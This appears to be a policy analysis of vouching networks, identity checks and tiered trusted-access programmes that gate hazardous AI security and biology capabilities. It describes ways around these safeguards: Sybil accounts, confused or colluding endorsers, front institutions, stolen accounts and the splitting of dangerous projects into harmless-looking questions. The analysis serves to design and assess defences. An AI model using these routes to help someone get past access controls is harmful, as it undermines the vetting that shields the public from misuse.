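# Vouching networks as a way to grant access to hazardous AI capabilities

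## What vouching for access means and who has proposed it

AI models can help with computer security and biology, and much of that help is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Developers therefore refuse many such requests from the general public and fulfil them only for people they have vetted, mostly by checking identity documents and employers. In a vouching network, researchers who already have access would vouch for newcomers, who could later vouch for others, and the developer would decide whom to let in based on the pattern of endorsements. Some professional groups and software projects have admitted members in roughly this way for decades. Applying the method to AI models is a recent idea, and in its most developed version only universities and companies can endorse people, not individual colleagues.

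A hospital's security team may know of several hundred flaws in its software but have time to repair only ten this week. One good way to find out which flaws matter is to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that breaks in through a flaw. A model that can write one saves days of work for the security team, but also for an extortion gang, whose request could use exactly the same words. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's generally available models block most security work.

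In biology, even questions that sound like coursework can have both legitimate and harmful uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with an example: which features of a virus's surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine designer needs to know because a vaccine has to show those features to the immune system, but the answer would also help someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asks and why, and the text of a request can't establish either, because anyone can claim to work on vaccines. A safety system that reads only text will therefore refuse some legitimate researchers and help some attackers. Attackers can also split a plainly dangerous project into dull questions that each get an answer.

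A *dual-use capability* is something a model can do that serves both legitimate research and attacks. Because a request alone doesn't reliably show which purpose it serves, developers distinguish between users instead. An *access tier* is a level of permission that determines which dual-use requests a model will fulfil for a given user. Anthropic now runs three such tiers for security professionals, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces trusted access to a biology model for vetted developers and US government partners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), tiers are attractive because they let a developer match capability to demonstrated need. This leaves open how an applicant should demonstrate that need.

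### Identity, affiliation, competence and intent

An admission rule can depend on who an applicant is, where they work, whether they are competent, and what they intend. These are separate questions, but rules often treat them as one.

An *identity check* verifies that an applicant is the real person or registered organisation they claim to be, as far as their documents can show. A work email address or company registration also gives some evidence of where they work. None of this shows whether they are competent, and it bears on intent only through deterrence, because someone who has handed over a passport knows that investigators can find them afterwards.

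A *vouch* is a recorded statement by an admitted member that the developer should admit a named applicant. The person or institution that gives it is the *endorser*. An endorser claims to know the applicant's competence and intent, which documents leave out. Endorsers often have good grounds for judging competence, since somebody who has shared a laboratory or a code base with the applicant for two years has seen the work. They have weaker grounds for judging intent, because they have to infer it from conduct, and a patient attacker will behave well for as long as it takes. Competence suggests that the applicant has a professional use for the capability, but it is also what makes a hostile applicant dangerous, so a vouch that somebody is an excellent virologist should not carry much weight alone.

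Access checks go wrong when a developer uses the answer to one question about an applicant to answer another. For example, a university email address is evidence of affiliation. A developer who treats it as evidence of good intent is assuming that universities employ very few attackers. That assumption may well be right, but it is about universities in general and is weak evidence about the individual applicant.

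### How a vouching network works

Suppose a developer wants to open a restricted biology model to vaccine researchers and begins with thirty scientists its staff know. These thirty are the *seeds*, the members trusted from the start. One seed vouches for a former student, who gets access and later vouches for a collaborator abroad. The two vouches form an *endorsement chain*, a series of vouches that leads from a seed to an applicant. The developer has never met the collaborator, so it relies on the student's judgement of the collaborator and the seed's judgement of the student. But the seed may have meant only that the student was safe, not that the student was a good judge of other people. A network in which members certify one another, with no central office certifying everyone, is a *web of trust*.

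A *trust metric* is a rule that determines, from the network of vouches, whom to accept. Formally, the members and applicants are points in a graph, and each vouch is an arrow from endorser to applicant. The metric takes this graph and the set of seeds and returns the set of accepted accounts. For example, a trust metric might accept anyone connected to a seed by a chain of at most three vouches, or anyone with vouches from two members.

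One hostile member can quickly defeat the two-vouch rule. The attacker opens an account under an invented name, vouches for it, and persuades one honest member to do the same. The fake account then becomes a member. After that, the attacker needs no more help, because the attacker and the first fake can vouch for a second fake, then a third, and so on without limit.

*Sybil accounts* are false identities run by the same party. The honest colleague in the story is a *confused member*, an honest member misled into vouching for a hostile one. That colleague's vouch is an *attack edge*, a vouch from an honest member to a hostile account. If the colleague had knowingly helped, it would be *collusion*, which is cooperation among admitted members to admit someone the developer should refuse. Better metrics limit the damage according to the number of attack edges, however many Sybil accounts there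 are, and an attacker cannot create attack edges alone.

Every access rule produces two kinds of error. A *false admission* grants access to someone who will misuse it, and a *false refusal* denies access to a legitimate researcher. Tightening a rule usually reduces false admissions but increases false refusals. If the developer requires three vouches instead of two, some attackers will be kept out, but so will every honest newcomer who knows only two members. The remedy for a false admission is *revocation*, which means withdrawing a vouch or the access that rests on it, and it can only prevent future harm.

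### Four threats

How well these safeguards work depends on who is seeking access. A lone impostor with no accomplices and little money poses as a researcher using a forged letter or a convincing website. Identity checks should be most useful against this kind of impostor. Vouches should help too, since an impostor has no real colleagues to ask, although a likeable stranger can sometimes get a vouch from someone generous.

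A hostile insider is a legitimately employed researcher who intends harm, either when admitted or later. Their documents are all genuine, so they correctly pass an identity check. Close colleagues are among the few people in a position to notice anything wrong, but they may also be the least inclined to suspect it.

An organised group with patience and money, such as a state intelligence service, can found a company, register it properly, staff it with qualified people and wait. It can also spend years befriending honest members of the network, or place several of its own people there to vouch for one another. Vouching slows such a group down, but also gives it something new to attack.

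The last threat is a stolen account. A thief who takes over an honest member's login gets that member's access tier, and no admission rule helps, because the member was correctly admitted. In a vouching network the thief can also vouch for others, which they couldn't do in a system that relies only on identity checks.

### Universities and companies as endorsers

*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It covers biological design tools, which are AI systems that predict the structure of proteins or design new proteins and genomes. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a designed sequence whether it is dangerous, and comparison with known pathogens cannot catch novel designs. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the host of such a tool should also consider whether it trusts the user. They borrow the method from banking, where "know your customer"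 rules require banks to verify clients and watch their accounts for signs of money laundering.

Under their scheme, a researcher applies to the home institution rather than to the host. Before vouching, the institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, checks government exclusion lists such as the US sanctions list, and judges whether the proposed use is legitimate. The host keeps a list of institutions whose vouches it accepts and sets its own criteria for the list, which might include a biosafety committee, federal research funding with oversight attached, or a clean compliance record. The requirements get stricter as the tools get more dangerous, from fairly low for small protein models to high for models that can design whole genomes.

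In trust-network terms, the institutions are the seeds, the chains are one vouch long, and the trust metric is a lookup in a list. Because the chains are so short, Sybil accounts cannot vouch for more Sybil accounts. But an institution that becomes careless, or was a front from the start, can admit any number of people until somebody notices.

People without an institution need a sponsor. A university may sponsor a visiting scholar, a collaborator or an independent researcher. It then submits the request, vets the person and the project, takes on the oversight, and loses standing with the host if things go wrong. Small biotechnology firms could find an established partner in the same way, or pay a third-party vetting organisation that accepts the same responsibilities. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor somebody is a useful signal of risk. This seems too simple,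 because a university lawyer who sees liability and no benefit will turn away a good independent researcher, and the host would then count the lawyer's caution against the applicant. A vetting firm that lives on applicants' fees has the opposite bias, since those applicants expect approval.

Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users, or fails to deal with misconduct among its own researchers, risks losing access for everyone it employs. They also want hosts to share a registry of exclusions, limited to objective categories such as confirmed misrepresentation, so that an expelled institution cannot simply move to a competitor. They acknowledge that a single host may hesitate to expel a paying customer, and the registry helps with this problem. It does less to make the penalty proportionate. Cutting off a university with five hundred biologists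 because of two bad ones would wrongly deny access to the other 498. Everyone involved knows this beforehand, so the threat may deter less than its size suggests.

After admitting a user who has been vouched for, the host would also screen outputs and monitor the user's behaviour over time, and human reviewers would decide on any suspension before it took effect. The vouch helps at this stage too, because it comes with a declared purpose. If a researcher whose stated project is an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can see why and let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely at the same output from someone who said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes.

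Feldman and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Federal Select Agent Program, which governs laboratory access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under that program, institutions register, appoint responsible officials and decide who works with what, but the government also runs a security risk assessment on the individuals through the Department of Justice. *Know your scientist* keeps federal vetting of individuals only as an option for the riskiest models, so its ordinary version is weaker than the Select Agent Program.

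Feldman and colleagues write that the scheme's strength lies in deterring lone actors and making misuse traceable. They concede that a well-resourced state could set up front institutions and that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders. In the February 2026 preprint, they also conceded that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect, but the journal version replaces this remark with one about the consequences such a user would face. They support their claims with reasoning and analogy but offer no trial.

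One of their arguments does not carry over to security. They reason that requiring an affiliation has little downside in biology, because a designed protein has no practical effect until somebody makes and tests it in a laboratory, and most people with laboratories have institutions. Security researchers need only a laptop, and many capable ones work alone, so a rule that admits people only through employers would exclude them.

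### Proposals that rely on checks and credentials

Most other proposals in this area rely little or not at all on endorsers. The fullest is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It draws on six case studies of biological data and tools, interviews with fifteen other people, and a workshop. The framework bases the conditions of access on the tool's risk and on whether the user downloads the whole model or works through an interface that the host can monitor.

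| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

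The checks behind these phrases separate the questions about an applicant unusually clearly. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated check of an email address or phone number and show an affiliation, which can be membership of a relevant group. When access requires a reason, the user must also prove their identity with more certainty, by video call or government identification, and show that they belong to the scientific community through publications, conferences or a company with a relevant mission. When access requires a specific project, the host looks at grant documents and institutional oversight, and may contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

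That last call is close to a vouch, but the person on the phone only confirms facts and takes no responsibility for the applicant. Carter and Butchello come closer when they discuss platforms that host tools for an existing community, such as researchers with a common funder. They suggest that membership, collaboration or sponsorship within the community could help establish legitimacy, and they think this may suit high-risk tools especially well. They don't say who would sponsor, how many sponsors an applicant would need or what a bad sponsor would lose. In one of their case studies, a small foundation that shares biological datasets uses an informal version of this approach. It has dealt mainly with people it already knows, so it has felt no need for formal verification. This plausibly works for people the foundation knows, but it stops working when strangers apply.

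Carter and Butchello also warn that measures of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. This is the best reason to want an alternative to institutional standing. Whether vouching can serve as one depends on who the seeds are. A good scientist at a little-known laboratory may have a collaborator in the network who can vouch for them, or may know nobody in it.

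In computer security, the comparable idea is called differential access, in which developers shape access to their models so that defenders gain more than attackers. In one version, filters block requests such as exploit writing for ordinary users but allow them for authorised researchers. Those researchers might be academics or participants in bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They would pass an identity check on signing up, authenticate again whenever they use the advanced features, and accept closer logging. An independent body could accredit them, which would help where the developer competes with an applicant's employer. This arrangement involves no vouching, but it does introduce evidence that neither a passport nor an endorsement supplies, which is a record of flaws the applicant has found and responsibly reported. Such a record is evidence of competence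 and, to some extent, of past conduct, and people with no institution can earn one.

Wybitul proposes sorting the content as well as the users. Experts would divide a field into categories by risk, and each category would have its own verification requirement. In the worked example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The system refuses restricted categories by default and tells the user which verification would give access to them. Wybitul puts the price of a commercial identity check at under two dollars per user.

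Wybitul argues that for requests models already refuse, such a system can only help legitimate users, who can either verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. Safety need not suffer if verification is strict enough to deter almost all adversaries. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which is hard to meet because a hostile insider in a high-security laboratory already holds the certificate. For requests that models currently answer, verification adds a burden, which Wybitul tries to put an upper limit on. Even if every question related to pathogens required verification, only about 0.85% of all queries would be affected. An existing safety filter, for comparison, wrongly refuses around 0.5%. The 0.85% figure is an average over all users, so it understates the burden on virologists, who would bear nearly all of it.

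Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulating bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, control access through three tiers. The top tier uses identity, logging and revocation as controls, and endorsers have no role in the model.

Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, describes a hackathon prototype called KYR-Bio. It responds to the complaint that every AI tool provider and DNA supplier vets the same researcher separately, which wastes effort and is hardest on people without a large institution behind them. In KYR-Bio, a human reviewer examines an applicant's file once and approves particular uses. The issuer then signs a digital credential that the researcher can present to any participating provider. Without seeing the file, the provider checks the signature, expiry date and approved uses, and confirms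 that the credential has not been revoked and that the person presenting it is its rightful holder. The provider refuses the request if it cannot get a fresh revocation list.

Chew offers these cryptographic checks in place of institutional vouching, but the two do different jobs. A valid signature proves that a certain issuer approved a certain holder for a certain purpose. It does not prove that the issuer judged well, which in KYR-Bio depends on a reviewer reading documents. The same credential could carry a university's vouch, or the vouches of three colleagues, and would make either easier to withdraw. The design adds protection against stolen accounts, because a thief would need the holder's device or key as well as the credential, but the evidence for this is thin. The prototype passed all its tests, which included eight invented applicants and 22 verification cases, but the tests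 used a simulated proof of possession. Chew also says they do not show whether reviewers would classify real applicants correctly. Insiders, coercion and credential laundering remain unsolved problems.

### Colleagues as endorsers

Of these authors, only Feldman and colleagues base admission on vouches, and those vouches come from institutions. Carter and Butchello allow for sponsorship within a community, which could mean sponsorship by peers.

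An institution and a colleague know different things about an applicant. The institution has hiring records, ethics approvals and perhaps a disciplinary file, but the official who signs may never have met the applicant. A colleague has seen how the applicant treats rules when nobody is checking, but may also be a friend, owe the applicant a favour, or be a student whose supervisor asked for the signature. Institutions are easy to find and have a lot to lose, while a developer can take little from a colleague except their own access. Because there are far more colleagues than institutions, it is easier for an independent researcher to find an endorser, and equally for an attacker to find a confused member who will vouch for them.

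The closest thing to a design for peer vouching in AI access is an undated description by a startup, Percival Labs, of its own planned system. Those who vouch for a user of AI services put up money as a stake. If the user misbehaves, the system suspends the account, and each endorser forfeits between 25% and 100% of the stake, depending on the severity of the offence. Endorsers also temporarily lose reputation, which reduces their own access and their ability to vouch for others. Part of the forfeited money goes to the provider that reported the offence, to reward detection, though this also rewards false accusations.

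Percival Labs expects endorsers to take care because mistakes cost them money. That is plausible for people to whom the sum matters, but an organised group can write the stake off as a business expense. A doctoral student might not be able to afford to vouch at all, even though they may know better than anyone what a labmate is doing.

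## How AI developers check users today and how well identity checks hold

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for admitting users to restricted security work, and OpenAI also has rules for biology. A vouching network would have to do better than these rules, or at least catch some of the applicants they miss. A few endorsements already count under these rules, although neither company calls them vouches.

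### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic gave vetted security professionals a single level of access. It now offers three tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions for each. Approval relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and its more capable Mythos models, but not the safeguards in other fields, including biology.

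| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
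| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because demand is high. An organisation waiting for a decision on a higher tier can use a lower one if it qualifies. Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

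Every application begins with an identity check. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and a phone with a camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals and organisations both describe the security work they want to do.

Defense Access requires little else. Applicants attest that they log in with more than a password and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require login methods that resist phishing. These precautions protect against stolen accounts but do not test whether the applicant is honest.

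Anthropic requires different proof of competence from different kinds of applicants for Red Team Access. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems with permission, must document the employer's security programme. An audited security certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for at least a year is enough. The team must also name its leader, state its size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except that they don't have to document a security programme.

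A commercial testing firm needs only one of the following: authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws; a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw; an accreditation such as CREST; or full membership of the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

A smaller firm with none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers on staff with certifications in offensive security. It also needs a statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

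Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government and has no fixed list of required documents. The organisation must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain which work it can't do in the Red Team tier.

Most of this evidence concerns competence and standing, though a CVE credit is also some evidence of conduct because it records that someone reported a flaw. The items that bear most directly on intent are the confirmation that someone authorises each test and the statement that the organisation runs background checks on its staff. Both come from the applicant, so they are least reliable when the organisation itself is hostile, which is the case that matters most.

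Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. An independent researcher credited with finding fifty flaws can't apply for the tier that permits exploit development, but a firm with one recent credit can. The researcher could set up a company and apply as a business, which suggests that the rule depends partly on legal form. The rule excludes some legitimate users, so it produces false refusals even if every identity check is correct. Anthropic may still have good reason for it, because an organisation can supervise its staff, control their devices and lose something if they misbehave, and a person working alone offers none of these safeguards.

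### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began with individuals. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot that combined identity checks with other signs of trustworthiness. According to the software developer Willison (2026), individuals photographed a government identity document, and a company called Persona processed the image. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

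In April, OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also says the company favours identity checks because it wants clear, objective criteria that it can increasingly automate, and because it thinks deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate.

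A vouching network would meet half of that objection, because many people would share the decisions and no central office would choose the defenders. But a colleague's opinion is less objective than a passport check and harder to automate. It would also favour applicants who know the right people, which OpenAI is trying to avoid. The company's early list of participants suggests that this is hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies and organisations that had signed up, and eight of them were large banks or asset managers.

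In May, OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each level of access permitted. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined, while the version with trusted access wrote the exploit and instructions for running it. When the user then asked for an attack on a live website, the trusted-access version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

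The names Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red date from August 2026. Blue relaxes safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Red gives access to the specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, fulfilled 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, fulfilled 95.0%.

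The test consists of requests that Blue isn't meant to serve, so it understates how useful Blue is for everyday defence. But it does show that someone who fools the identity check for Blue gains very little of the most hazardous capability, at least on that model, so the check for Red matters most.

To get Blue, an individual must be an adult, have a paid plan, pass the identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms each login. OpenAI tells applicants that completing these steps does not guarantee approval. The company weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, but it does not publish a list of qualifying evidence like Anthropic's.

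Organisations follow a different route, which starts with a form. Persona checks that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red and Blue require separate approvals, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further one.

The August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI acknowledges that some have it as an exception. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, relax their standard safeguards only under Red, so an independent researcher can get reduced refusals on older models but not on the latest ones. OpenAI began with individuals, but its rule for the upper tier is now much the same as Anthropic's.

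Applicants who fail verification at either company can do little except try again. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, according to the company's troubleshooting guide. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, objects to this kind of arrangement. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic's lists answer the question about criteria better than OpenAI's general factors do.

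### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used a simpler method for its first Mythos model and chose the recipients itself. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group that included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had models of similar strength.

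Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations at about 40, compared with the thousands of people OpenAI was preparing to verify. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to a group of about 50, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The new organisations included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. By August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a further expansion, in collaboration with the US government, for organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

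The members of Glasswing resemble the seeds of a vouching network, except that they can't bring anyone else in. This closed membership makes it very unlikely that an impostor will be admitted as a member organisation, but it also excludes nearly everyone with a legitimate need, and the developer's staff must judge each new candidate. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security and that AI companies now help decide which defenders have it. If members could vouch for others, the developer would share that power with them, but some would be judging their own competitors.

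### Biology

OpenAI's biology models, the GPT-Rosalind family, are available only through organisations and laboratories. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology with the strongest models. Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator later accepts the terms.

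The conditions mostly concern how the organisation governs itself. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, requires the organisation to do research with a clear public benefit, have a way to report misconduct, have controls against insider misuse and name a person responsible for safety. The person who submits the form then passes a government identity check and gives basic information about the business.

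A separate OpenAI programme relaxes the biology safeguards on its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply to be verifiable, and the research to fit the institution's mission. The institution promises to review its staff's access periodically and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover certain costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. This gives the institution a financial reason to choose its users carefully, whereas Feldman and colleagues wanted to encourage such care mainly through the threat of lost access.

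Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI also pays for some developers' access to GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic was less far along in August 2026. Its Fable 5 model passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* promised trusted access for biologists in the future.

### Where vouches already count

Two of the documents in Anthropic's rules depend on other people's judgement of the applicant. One is proof of membership in FIRST, an association of incident responders that admits new teams sponsored by existing members. When Anthropic accepts this proof, it indirectly relies on those sponsors. But the sponsors agreed only to let a team into the association, and may not have considered whether it should have a model that writes exploits. They also face no penalty from Anthropic if the team misuses the model.

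The second item is the client reference that a smaller testing firm may submit. A client can say whether the firm did competent work and stayed within the agreed limits, but the firm chooses which client to ask and can send a test report or a statement of work instead. Neither the reference nor FIRST membership is compulsory, so a firm that nobody in the profession would recommend can still qualify on other evidence.

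Endorsement has the largest effect when organisations decide which of their own people get access. Once Anthropic approves a company, an administrator can add users without a new application. In the two higher tiers, these users must belong to the team named in the company's application and meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic has verified the company and the person who applied on its behalf, but in the Red Team tier it relies on the company's judgement for up to 74 others. Each addition is in effect an institutional vouch with a one-step chain, much like what Feldman and colleagues proposed for biology.

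OpenAI's plan for academic biology comes closer to endorsement by someone who knows the applicant's work. At US universities, the head of a laboratory applies for GPT-Rosalind and then controls who in the laboratory can use it. But laboratory heads want their research to go faster, and may find it awkward to refuse a student. The plan also doesn't let a collaborator in another department or country give access to somebody outside the laboratory.

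Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a vouch from an individual peer among the evidence it accepts from users applying for reduced safeguards. OpenAI's criteria are loose enough that a reviewer could consider a colleague's recommendation, but OpenAI does not state that applicants have a right to submit one or that the colleague is responsible for it.

OpenAI does let researchers invite colleagues to a program where less is at stake. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers will give 100,000 people at selected institutions free access to OpenAI's leading models, and participants can invite up to four collaborators. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* adds that collaborators must be verified people from the same institution, and that students can join only by invitation. The program's stated benefits do not include reduced safeguards. Still, its limits would suit a cautious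 trial of vouching for dual-use access, because one careless participant could invite only four people, all of whom the university could trace.

### How well identity checks hold

An identity check can include several tests, some much easier to defeat than others. The best public figures are for the weakest test, a code sent to a phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of buying a phone verification for a fake account across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

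Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports that the cheapest fake accounts cost about eight US cents. The Jerusalem Post reported that the throwaway phone numbers used to register them typically cost less than 30 cents each, based on a year of data from four sellers. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

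A phone number is therefore almost worthless for identifying anyone who can pay to get around the check. The NTI framework by Carter and Butchello lets a phone number count towards identifying a user, so identification has to depend mostly on the required affiliation. The index has no price for accounts that have passed a passport and selfie check, so it can't show what it would cost to get into Defense Access or Daybreak Blue under a false name.

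In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities by training their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its service, or roughly 670 per account. If phone verification cost 30 cents per account, verifying all 24,000 would cost $7,200, a negligible amount for a company that trains AI models.

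This shows that organised groups can create thousands of Sybil accounts on a commercial AI service, even where the developer's regional restrictions forbid them to use it. The true number may be higher, because Anthropic could count only the accounts it found. But these figures don't measure how often a document check fails, and they come from a different kind of abuse. Copying a model takes millions of answers, so the copier needs many accounts. Someone who wants a working exploit may need only one account, and a check that stops 99% of false applicants could still let that person through.

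Attackers have also done harm with models that anyone could buy. RUSI's analysis cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Stricter admission to the upper tiers can limit how much more an attacker gains from the restricted capabilities, but it cannot prevent attacks that succeed with an ordinary account.

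There is little public evidence on how well the stronger checks work. Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans, digital identity cards, student cards and temporary paper documents. According to its guidance on identity verification, Persona collects and holds the document and the selfie. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives error rates for these checks in its published rules. Judging the checks would require knowing how often they accept a forged document, match a document to the wrong face, or reject a genuine applicant, for example because of a worn document or a poor camera.

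OpenAI has disclosed that it found and corrected a technical fault in its own verification process, and that it removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to verify again under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI's notice doesn't give the number of accounts or describe the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault let in people who should have failed. Some of those who lost access were presumably honest researchers, for whom the correction was a false refusal, at least for a time.

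The two companies also share a supplier. Persona holds the documents for Anthropic's identity checks and verifies businesses for OpenAI, and according to Willison it also processes individuals' documents for OpenAI. A false document that gets past Persona once may well do so again, so approval by both companies is weaker evidence than two independent checks would be. This is a reason to consider vouches even if they turn out to be less accurate than document checks. A colleague who has worked with the applicant for years may make mistakes, but not because of a forged document.

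### Missing figures on wrong decisions

Neither company's programme pages say how many people applied, what share were approved, or how many approved users later misused their access. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate how often the companies wrongly admit or refuse applicants, or tell whether closing the upper tiers to individuals has kept out more attackers than researchers. Outside estimates of the price of a phone code and the number of fake ordinary accounts don't answer these questions, because they cover people who may not have faced the stronger checks.

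The companies could answer part of the question from their own records. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after a week, so it could report how many succeed once they send better documents. Many of them would have been wrongly refused the first time, although the figure would leave out everyone who gave up. OpenAI could report how many Blue users passed when they had to verify again.

False admissions are harder to count. Both companies monitor members' use, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose. The companies could publish how many members they remove for misuse, but that number would rise with better monitoring as well as with weaker admission checks, and it would omit attackers whose requests looked like ordinary security work. To account for them, a company would need to test its admission process, for example by having authorised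 testers apply under false pretences and reporting how many were admitted.

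## What mathematics says about resisting collusion

A vouching network for hazardous models would begin with no record of its mistakes, but some of its behaviour is predictable because a trust metric is a fixed rule. Computer scientists have proved how many members an attacker must corrupt to get a false account accepted under such a rule, and how many more false accounts can follow. Mathematics can't establish how hard it is to corrupt a member, because that depends on people.

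### Vouching without a central authority

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied computer networks whose members know one another only through the messages they exchange. Such a network might protect a file by keeping copies on five strangers' machines, but this gives no protection if one person runs all five. A member who wants to know whether two accounts belong to different parties can ask a trusted authority, test the accounts directly, or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur worked out what testing and vouching could achieve without a trusted authority.

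A test can show that two accounts belong to different parties only if the accounts must do something together that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Even then, a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, one party can take them in turn and pass as any number of members.

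Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose the network accepts any account that *q* accepted accounts vouch for. Douceur proved that *q* hostile parties inside the network can then admit an unlimited number of false accounts. The two-vouch rule, which an attacker could defeat with the help of one confused member, is the case *q* = 2. Raising *q* to five makes it harder to get the first five hostile accounts in, but those five can then admit any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a single weak attacker can get several names accepted by showing a different one to each group of *q* members. In a network of 300 honest members with a three-vouch rule, that attacker could collect 100 accepted names.

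Preventing all this without an authority would require all parties to have nearly equal resources, all members to test all accounts at the same time, and every applicant to obtain more vouches than there are hostile parties in the whole network. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. The last condition alone would be crippling, since a developer that suspected 20 hostile members among several thousand would have to demand 21 vouches from every applicant.

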